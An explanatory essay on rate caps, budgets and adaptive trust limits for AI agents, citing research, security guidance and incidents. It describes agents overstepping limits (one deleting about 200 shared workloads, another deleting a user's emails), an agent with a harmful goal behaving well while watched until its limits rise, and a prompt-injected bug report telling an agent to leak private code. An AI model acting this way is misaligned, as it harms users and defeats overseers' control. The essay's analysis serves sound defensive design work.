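Designers often combine signals into one score, which can hide a serious risk. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a software vendor's example that adds weighted probabilities and quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. A message with an 85 per cent chance of being a request for someone's credentials scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious.

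Zabolotnii tested a score of this kind on 174 invented cases in which a programming agent was about to change a file. With the example weights, it let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. With the threshold lowered so that any single warning blocked a change, the score gave the same decisions as a rule requiring every check to pass. But on 124 more cases, written by another company's model, both methods let through 35 of 79 faulty changes because none of the signals detected the faults.

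*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agents' permissions, scores an action on how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. It uses the highest of the three scores instead of combining them, so low scores can't offset a high one. An action that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 counts as 0.9, whereas the average would be 0.37.

### From signal to limit

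The simplest rule gives each type of action its own limit, as GitHub does with separate maximums for assigning work to agents and for starting other workflows. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a single budget for each agent, in which actions that change something use more of the budget than actions that only read. Such limits vary between actions but needn't change over time, so a company can test them like any fixed limit. GitHub advises projects to start with low limits, monitor which runs the software cancels, and raise the limits by hand as needed.

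Model APIs commonly raise a customer's limits through a series of tiers as it builds a good record. Between OpenAI's Build and Grow tiers, the limit on requests triples and the limit on tokens rises fortyfold. A customer's past payments are good evidence that it will pay the next bill, but they do little to show that its agents will avoid mistakes such as deleting the wrong files. The limit also applies to the account, so anyone who steals the key gets the owner's full allowance.

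Other proposals let an agent earn more freedom. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents' risks, would replace human approval with automatic approval once an agent has proved reliable. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four levels of freedom: an agent only drafts actions, acts after approval, acts with spot checks, or acts freely with later audits. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent can assess new customers freely but only draft contracts. Agents can't edit their own levels. The paper leaves open the hardest part of the design, which is how an agent's results should raise or lower a skill's level.

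A limit can also fall sharply after an alarm and recover slowly. Computers have long shared the internet this way. TCP Reno, an example in *CCA Reimagined* (2026), gradually increases how much data a computer sends and cuts that amount by a large fraction when the network shows signs of congestion.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to programming agents that share one model API. While replies come back quickly, its software raises the limit on simultaneous requests by half a request at a time. When replies slow down or fail, it halves the limit. A single error cuts a limit of eight to four, and it takes eight good readings to recover.

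In tests on a simulated API with ten or more agents running together, 72 to 100 per cent of agents failed without the software and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. Much of the improvement came from automatic retries. In a test with 11 agents, about 82 per cent failed when the software limited simultaneous requests and did nothing else.

This rule finds a network's capacity by repeatedly going slightly over it. That does little harm, because the sender soon learns that data is missing and can send it again. But if an agent's limit on deletions rises until something goes wrong, it will stop rising only after the agent has deleted something it shouldn't have, and nobody may miss the file for weeks.

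The strictest response to an alarm is a complete stop. Agyemang and colleagues' software blocks all requests when at least half of 20 recent requests have failed. After ten seconds it lets one request through, and if that succeeds, work resumes. This suits an overloaded server, since a normal reply suggests that the overload has passed. But a successful deletion doesn't show that an agent has stopped deleting the wrong things. After that kind of fault, a person should have to lift the stop, as European rules require for trading programs.

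### A practitioner's budget

Sachin Malhotra works on the Anthropic team that maintains the systems for testing and merging code. His talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes limits that depend mainly on the context of an action. The "token" is the digital pass that gives an agent its permissions.

Malhotra had let an agent use his own pass to delete unneeded workloads, which are jobs running on a shared cluster of computers. One step in selecting the workloads returned nothing, which left the delete command without a filter, so it matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the deleted jobs were long training runs, and Malhotra says some of those may not have saved their progress.

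Taking away the agent's permission to delete would prevent a repeat, but a person would then have to do every routine deletion. Malhotra instead limits every kind of write, meaning any action that changes something. An agent needs no approval until it has used up its allowance, which then refills over time. The allowance can be larger in the agent's own namespace, a separate section of the cluster, than in one it shares with others.

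This budget refills to the same level however the agent used it, so refilling doesn't make it adaptive. The limit changes with where and how the agent acts, but a long clean record doesn't raise it.

People keep control of rare, drastic actions. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped hourly deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace. Engineers can bypass this cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

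Malhotra decides which actions need a person by asking whether anyone would notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly switches a software test back on, the checks fail and an engineer can switch it off again. If it wrongly switches a test off, every check may pass while a bug reaches users. His team therefore lets agents switch tests on but not off.

He also asks whether the agent could undo the action and how bad a mistake would be. An agent may turn on a new feature for all internal users, because it can turn the feature off again. Releasing it to the public requires a second key that someone else holds.

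The team also watches for actions that look reasonable one at a time but are excessive together. One morning, an agent that investigates failed jobs opened far more investigations than usual, which alerted the engineer on duty. Dozens of the failures had the same cause, so the team added a written instruction to look for shared causes first. Malhotra reports that such instructions work about 80 per cent of the time, so the team puts the hard limits in a proxy, a program that handles all the agent's outgoing requests. The proxy also labels each request with the agent's identity, so the agent can't get a fresh budget by changing its name.

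Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the cleanup after a few tens of deletions. That depends on which deletions the limiter counts together. The 200 deleted workloads averaged ten per affected engineer, and if each engineer's ten had been in a separate namespace, a cap of ten an hour per namespace would have allowed them all. A second limit on the agent's total deletions across all namespaces would prevent this. The design comes from one team's experience, and Malhotra doesn't report how many accidents happened before and after it was introduced.

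### Alarms that come late or not at all

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule that cuts authority quickly and restores it slowly under different faults. They simulated 100 histories of a score that combined trust, stability and risk. The rule had six levels of authority. It raised the level by one after three consecutive readings well above the next threshold, and lowered it at once if the score fell by more than 0.1 in a single step. A second rule required three readings before changing the level in either direction.

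When the score collapsed in one step, the quick rule left the agent with more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the next 20 steps, compared with 9.8 for the slower rule. When the same fall was spread over ten steps, the quick rule never triggered because no single drop was large enough, and the agent kept too much authority for about 18 of the 20 steps. Under the slower rule, the agent kept too much authority for about as long as before.

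An alarm that responds only to sudden changes can therefore miss an agent that gets worse gradually. Shihab and colleagues suggest a second trigger for any low score, however gradual the decline, but haven't tested one. They also report that agents with identical current scores could be three levels apart because of their histories, which would make it hard for a supervisor to predict what an agent is allowed to do. The scores were artificial and the levels granted no actual permissions, so these numbers may not hold for real agents.

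Software that stops agents when their losses reach a limit can act too late, even if it works as designed. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk losing $250,000. A price alert led all of them to try to buy at once, for 50 steps of the simulation. The software stopped all purchases when observed losses reached $250,000. Total losses exceeded the limit by 3 per cent when each loss was reported immediately, and reached 2.2 times the limit when losses were reported 50 steps late.

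A fixed budget that deducted the estimated possible loss before each purchase stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, as long as the estimates were right. But when the burst of purchases also made losses harder to recover, the budget went over the limit in 59 per cent of runs. Raising the deduction once software detected the burst helped only if detection was almost immediate. With a delay of five steps, 39 per cent of runs still went over, and a delay of ten steps was no better than no detection.

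### Ten an hour, or two and rising

Suppose one company allows its agent ten deletions an hour. Another starts at two, raises the limit by one after each hour without an alarm, and halves it when there is an alarm. After $n$ hours without an alarm, the adaptive limit is $2 + n$, so it matches the fixed limit after eight hours and reaches 50 after 48.

The adaptive limit does much better when the agent works properly. If the job needs 20 deletions an hour, the fixed limit leaves half the work undone. With the adaptive limit, the agent falls behind at first but clears the backlog after 37 hours.

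Now suppose a fault makes every deletion wrong, and the agent deletes as much as the limit allows. Nobody notices for eight hours, so the adaptive rule counts these as clean hours too and keeps raising the limit.

| When the fault strikes | Adaptive limit at that point | Wrong deletions in 8 hours, adaptive | Wrong deletions in 8 hours, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 44 | 80 |
| After 8 clean hours | 10 | 108 | 80 |
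| After 24 clean hours | 26 | 236 | 80 |
| After 48 clean hours | 50 | 428 | 80 |

An alarm every hour would reduce the number of wrong deletions, but the adaptive limit would still allow more of them in six hours than the fixed one. If the software rounds down, the adaptive limit would fall from 50 to 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, allowing 97 wrong deletions in total. The fixed limit would allow 60.

The adaptive limit also depends on how often the alarm goes off, however much harm a deletion does. The limit settles into a cycle between 10 and 20 if an alarm follows every ten clean hours, and between 48 and 96 if one follows every 48. Two equally dangerous agents could therefore have very different limits because one agent's monitor raises more false alarms.

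With a fixed limit, people can work out the worst outcome in advance and test it. The limit doesn't depend on an estimate of risk, and an agent can't raise it by behaving well. But a limit of ten deletions an hour is too low for an agent clearing out temporary files and too high for one working on customer records. A fixed limit can also cover too long a period. Microsoft points out in its description of TokenOps, its cost-control system, that a monthly budget can't stop a single run from using hundreds of model calls on a task that isn't worth them.

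Adaptive limits can respond to these differences by allowing more actions during routine work and slowing an agent down when it does something unusual. However, a false alarm delays useful work, and failing to detect a problem raises the limit on an agent that is already causing damage.

### What a good record proves

Forty-eight hours without a complaint may be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If the agent deleted nothing in that time, the record is no evidence about its deletions. If it made one deletion an hour and got one in 17 wrong on average, it would still have about a five per cent chance of a perfect record. At 50 deletions an hour, the same agent would make about three mistakes an hour. Any increase in the cap is therefore better based on the number of actions someone has checked than on the number of hours without a complaint.

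An agent's record can also stop being relevant when the operator changes its model, gives it new tools or moves it to a larger job. Summer Yue's email agent had done well on a small test inbox before it began deleting messages from her real one.

More seriously, an agent with a harmful goal, or an attacker who controls it, could behave well until its limit has been raised. Employees can do this too, but they risk their jobs and reputations. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents don't face penalties or career incentives in the way people do. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about an employee.

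Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, try to make earned trust easier to lose. Their software keeps one running total for successes and another for failures. At each check, it multiplies both totals by a number $\gamma$ below 1, so that old evidence fades, and then adds 1 for a success or a larger penalty $\omega$ for a failure. Trust is the success total divided by the sum of both. If an agent succeeds in a share $\rho$ of its checks, its trust settles around

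$$T = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \omega(1-\rho)}.$$

With a penalty of 3, an agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks has a trust of 0.75, and one that passes 30 per cent has about 0.13.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and an agent has a long, perfect record. One failure lowers its trust score from 1 to 0.86, and the next success raises it only to 0.87. Without the fading, an agent with 1,000 successes would still have a trust score of 0.997 after its first failure.

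Nipu and colleagues also keep separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and cooperation. In their simulation, an agent stays cooperative to keep its permissions while its accuracy collapses. The software withdraws the permissions within a few interactions, because a high cooperation score can't make up for a low accuracy score. The simulation assumes a check detects the collapse. An agent that passes every check until it takes a single ruinous action would lose trust only after doing the damage.

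### A fixed ceiling above an adaptive limit

A company can keep some of the benefits of both designs by letting the limit adapt only up to a fixed ceiling. If $A_t$ is the adaptive limit in hour $t$ and $C$ the ceiling, the agent's limit is

$$L_t = \min(A_t, C).$$

The response time determines the ceiling. If the company can tolerate 40 wrong deletions and needs two hours to notice and stop the agent, $C$ should be 20 an hour. The adaptive limit would reach that after 18 clean hours and stay there. In the earlier example, a fault after 48 clean hours would then cause 160 wrong deletions in eight hours instead of 428. That is still four times what the company can tolerate, because people took eight hours to respond instead of two. Errors in the signal can still hold up useful work, but they can no longer raise the limit above 20 an hour.

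Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate version. An agent starts with few permissions and can borrow others by drawing on a budget that refills. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use up more of the budget. A fixed limit also forbids certain combinations of permissions, however much budget remains. In their example, a public bug report contains a malicious message instructing an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository (a project's store of code) each minute, until the budget can't cover the ninth. The fixed limit stops it from publishing anything, because an agent that has read both untrusted text and private data may not write to a public place in the same session.

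In that example, the ceiling prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read. The example is a short simulation with numbers chosen to illustrate the design, and nobody has yet shown that real agents would respond sensibly to the costs.

The company could instead fix the limit at 20 from the start. The adaptive limit is useful if new agents make more mistakes than established ones, or if alarms usually mean that something is wrong. If neither is true, it delays the work for 18 hours without making the agent much safer, and the fixed limit is simpler.

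The ceiling protects the company only if the agent can't raise it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a person approve and record any increase in autonomy. Similarly, Zabolotnii proposes that low confidence may reduce an agent's freedom, but high confidence never lets it skip a required check. Software can then tighten a limit within seconds, but someone must examine the reasons for an increase above the ceiling before it takes effect. For urgent work, Mohammadi would have a human authority grant a separate, recorded allowance and leave the ordinary budget unchanged.

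A system that limits each agent also needs a limit on the group. In Mohammadi's simulation, every order passed the individual limits on purchase size and rate, yet the 50 agents together exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same company limit, the factor was 48.

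## Proposals to limit how fast AI agents may act

Most of the limits on AI agents described so far are ones companies chose for their own products. Security organisations, government agencies and researchers have also proposed limits for others to adopt. These proposals concern how much a running agent may do in a given time, unlike calls to slow the development of more capable AI.

### Security guidance

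OWASP recommended rate limits in its 2025 entry on excessive agency but gave no method for choosing them. That December, OWASP (2025) published a separate list of risks for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, by the software developer Will Velida, quotes its advice that each tool should have its own maximum rate and that software between the agent and its tools should check every call before it runs. Under the same advice, an agent that exceeds a ceiling on cost, rate or tokens should automatically slow down or lose access. Whoever runs the agent would set and enforce all these limits.

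Velida tried to follow this advice with an assistant that answers questions about his own health data through 12 read-only tools. He worried that a malicious prompt could make it fetch 100 years of data and run up his model and server bills. His tools therefore reject any request that covers more than 365 days, so fetching 100 years of one kind of data would take about 100 calls instead of one. He hasn't yet built a cap on the number of calls, but suggests 20 per conversation, which would allow about 20 years of that data. An attacker who can start new conversations would get 20 more calls with each, so Velida would also need a limit across conversations. The gateway that handles all his tools' requests can enforce that limit, and revoking its key stops every tool at once.

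OWASP's agentic list also covers cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others. The security company Aikido gives the example of a planning agent that hallucinates and sends destructive tasks to several other agents. The remedies it lists include rate limits and circuit breakers, which cut off part of a system when a measure such as the number of errors passes a threshold. Adversa AI, another security company, argues that agents that delegate work can bypass people's step-by-step checks.

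A cap on how often a planning agent can delegate would slow the spread of its errors to other agents. If the planner can assign one task a minute and each task allows 50 actions, the other agents can take at most 500 actions on its faulty tasks in the first ten minutes. This bound fails if those agents can delegate tasks themselves.

OWASP (2026) updated its list of risks for language-model applications in August. According to Citadelo, a security firm, the advice on excessive agency changed little. The advice on "unbounded consumption", meaning runaway use of computing resources, changed more. Invicti, which sells security software, reports that this risk rose from tenth place to sixth. It says OWASP now calls for spending caps and circuit breakers for individual agents because a limit on requests is no longer enough. A limit of 100 requests a minute could allow spending of $1 a minute if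 each request costs a cent, or $200 if each costs two dollars.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to set separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day, and to cap the number of tool calls in a session. One reason is that the customer pays for everything in the model's context again each time the model runs. If every call adds $k$ tokens that stay in the context, the model will have read about

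$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of tool results after $n$ calls. With 1,000 tokens a call, that is 210,000 tokens after 20 calls and 20.1 million after 200. Cutting the number of calls by 90 per cent therefore cuts this part of the bill by about 99 per cent.

### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, by the law firm Crowell, describes it as the first guidance specifically on agents from these five countries, known as the Five Eyes.

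In its summary of the advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends that organisations introduce agents gradually and keep them to low-risk tasks, with strict limits on their permissions, continuous monitoring and human oversight. In the harm inequality, low-risk tasks reduce $h$, and monitoring can shorten $T$. The summary doesn't mention rate caps, but introducing agents gradually reduces $N(T)$, as a cap would. If each agent takes at most one action a minute, ten agents can take 100 actions in ten minutes, while a thousand can take 10,000.

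Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends technical and other measures to reduce the risks, according to MDDI's official announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies don't have to follow the framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. That accountability gives a company a reason to cap how fast its agents act even if no rule requires it, at least where it expects to pay for the damage.

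### Research proposals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an older way to limit a system, which he called stunting. Developers would restrict a system's intellectual abilities or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. Bostrom warned that a system stunted too little might work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much would be of little use.

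An action-rate cap avoids part of this dilemma because it doesn't limit the agent's reasoning. But the agent can use that reasoning to look for a way around the cap, so Bostrom's worry about too little stunting still applies.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that the companies deploying some agents should make them stop periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. This works well with a rate cap, which can't by itself limit the total harm if nobody notices a fault. An agent that may take five actions a minute and must stop every two hours can take at most 600 actions before someone must review it. As with Europe's trading throttle, the protection depends on whether that person finds the fault before restarting the agent.

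Limits on individual agents can fail to prevent problems caused by interactions between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, discusses the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour while trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far, whoever caused the movement.

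In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed letting agents trade with one another in "sandbox" markets with controlled links to the human economy. Their *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) listed circuit breakers among the safeguards for such markets. A market's operator could apply these to every agent in it, including agents built by other companies. The operator could also cap how much could leave the sandbox each hour. With a cap of $10,000 an hour, a fault that took three hours to stop could move at most $30,000 into the human economy, even if agents traded freely inside. A sandbox would offer much less protection if the same agents could also trade outside it.

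### Losing to a faster rival

A company that caps its agent may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two freight brokers use agents to bid for deliveries, and the first acceptable bid wins. A cap of 20 bids an hour needn't delay any single bid, so the capped broker loses nothing if only ten suitable deliveries appear in an hour. If 60 appear, it can bid on at most 20 and must leave at least 40 to its rival.

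Suppose each broker earns $100,000 a year when both have caps. A broker that removes its cap takes $50,000 of business from a capped rival, but pays $a$ thousand dollars a year on average for accidents the cap would have prevented. The table shows a broker's yearly earnings in thousands of dollars.

| | Rival has a cap | Rival has no cap |
|---|---|---|
| Broker has a cap | 100 | 50 |
| Broker has no cap | 150 − $a$ | 100 − $a$ |

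If $a$ is below 50, the broker earns more without a cap, whatever the rival does. With $a$ at 20, both brokers remove their caps and earn $80,000 each, though they would have earned $100,000 each if both had kept them. The bidding website could prevent this by giving every broker the same limit.

If $a$ is above 50, the broker would lose more from accidents than it gained by removing the cap, so competition is no reason to remove it. But $a$ includes only what the broker pays. If accidents cost $60,000 a year and customers bear half without compensation, $a$ is 30 and the broker removes the cap. The competition objection is therefore strongest where companies don't pay for the harm their agents do.

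In the example, faster bidding only moves business from one broker to another. If it also got goods delivered sooner, a common cap would make customers worse off, and the website's operator would have to weigh that against the accidents.

### Defending against fast attacks

Attackers won't cap their own agents, so a defender whose agents are capped may be too slow. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) urged leaders to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences. About seven weeks earlier, they had advised keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

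Defensive software can also do great damage by acting fast. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that protects many machines could make a similar mistake.

If the update had gone to only 1,000 machines a minute, it would have reached 78,000 before CrowdStrike withdrew it, less than one per cent of the number that crashed. But at that rate, an urgent fix for a real attack would take nearly six days to reach all 8.5 million. An accelerating schedule would work much better. If the company updated 1,000 machines in the first ten minutes and doubled the number in each ten-minute period after that, the faulty update would have reached about 230,000 machines in 78 minutes, and a good one would reach all 8.5 million in about two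 hours and ten minutes. Both estimates for the faulty update assume that CrowdStrike would have noticed the fault just as quickly with far fewer computers crashing.

Two hours may still be too slow against a worm like Slammer, which infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The defender then has to either accept a greater risk of mistakes or prepare defences that don't depend on a last-minute update.

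Much defensive work doesn't need a cap on outside actions. For example, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log of July's attack, and reading a log doesn't disconnect any computers, however fast the agents do it. A cap matters more for actions such as isolating machines or blocking accounts, but an attacker could exploit it. If an agent may isolate 40 machines an hour, the attacker could make 40 unimportant machines look infected and then attack the important ones. The operator could reserve part of the allowance for important machines, or let a person on duty authorise more isolations.

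### When delay is expensive

In some uses, a late action does more harm than a mistaken one. Suppose a bank's agent freezes payment cards when it detects suspected fraud. One day, thieves steal the details of 5,000 cards and take an average of $20 an hour from each until the agent freezes it. On another day, a fault makes the agent start freezing the cards of 100,000 innocent customers, at a cost of $10 each, and staff take two hours to stop it.

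| Cap on freezes | Loss from the theft | Loss from the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 an hour | $2.5 million | $2,000 |
| 1,000 an hour | $250,000 | $20,000 |
| None | close to zero | $1 million |

With a cap of 100 an hour, the agent needs 50 hours to freeze all the stolen cards, so each stays open for 25 hours on average. This cap adds $2.5 million to the loss from a theft, compared with having no cap, and saves $998,000 when there is a fault. It is worthwhile only if the bank expects at least two and a half faults for every such theft. A cap of 1,000 an hour adds only $250,000 to the loss from a theft and saves $980,000 when there is a fault, so it is worthwhile unless such thefts are at least about four times as common as faults.

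In this example, delay is a good argument against a very tight cap but a much weaker one against having a cap at all. The right limit depends on how often the bank expects each problem to occur, and the bank may have little evidence about a fault that has never happened.

The case for exempting an action from a rate cap is stronger when a delay can kill. A hospital agent might page doctors about dangerous blood results and also order drugs. Making its pages wait in a queue would be hard to justify, because a false page wastes a few minutes but a late one could lead to a patient's death. The hospital could leave pages uncapped and have a pharmacist approve the drug orders, since a mistaken order can also kill. It would still need to monitor the number of pages, because a flood of false ones could hide a real one.

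### Other people's agents

A cap on one operator's agents doesn't limit other operators' agents. Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs using AI agents from four companies, each with 25,000 users. If one company limits each user to ten applications a day and the other three allow 200, employers could still receive 15.25 million applications a day, compared with 20 million if all four allowed 200. The company with the lower limit would make its product less useful to its customers and reduce the maximum number of applications by less than a quarter.

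The job site can do much more by setting the limit itself. If it accepts ten applications a day from each person, it will receive at most a million a day from these users, whichever agents they use. The site's limit also covers agents that run on their owners' computers.

Such a limit depends on the site being able to tell people apart. Someone with 20 accounts could send 200 applications a day, so the site may have to check identities, which costs money and reduces privacy. Employers may also use many sites, each of which counts only its own applications.

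### The legal position

A law could bind every operator at once, but as of December 2026 a search found none that caps the action rate of AI agents in general. The European limits on trading programs cover only one industry. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't limit how many actions a system may take before someone interrupts it.

A single legal limit for all agents would be hard to choose. Sixty actions a minute would be far too many for bank transfers and too few for an agent that searches thousands of documents. The law would also have to define an action so that a script with a thousand operations didn't count as a single action.

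Instead of setting limits themselves, lawmakers could make it illegal to evade limits that others set. In the US, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to use a bot or other means to get around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce their own purchase limits. A similar law for agents could help a job site act against people who use false accounts to evade its limits. It would do much less for victims who have no website or gateway at which to set a limit, such as people who receive fraudulent calls from thousands of different numbers.
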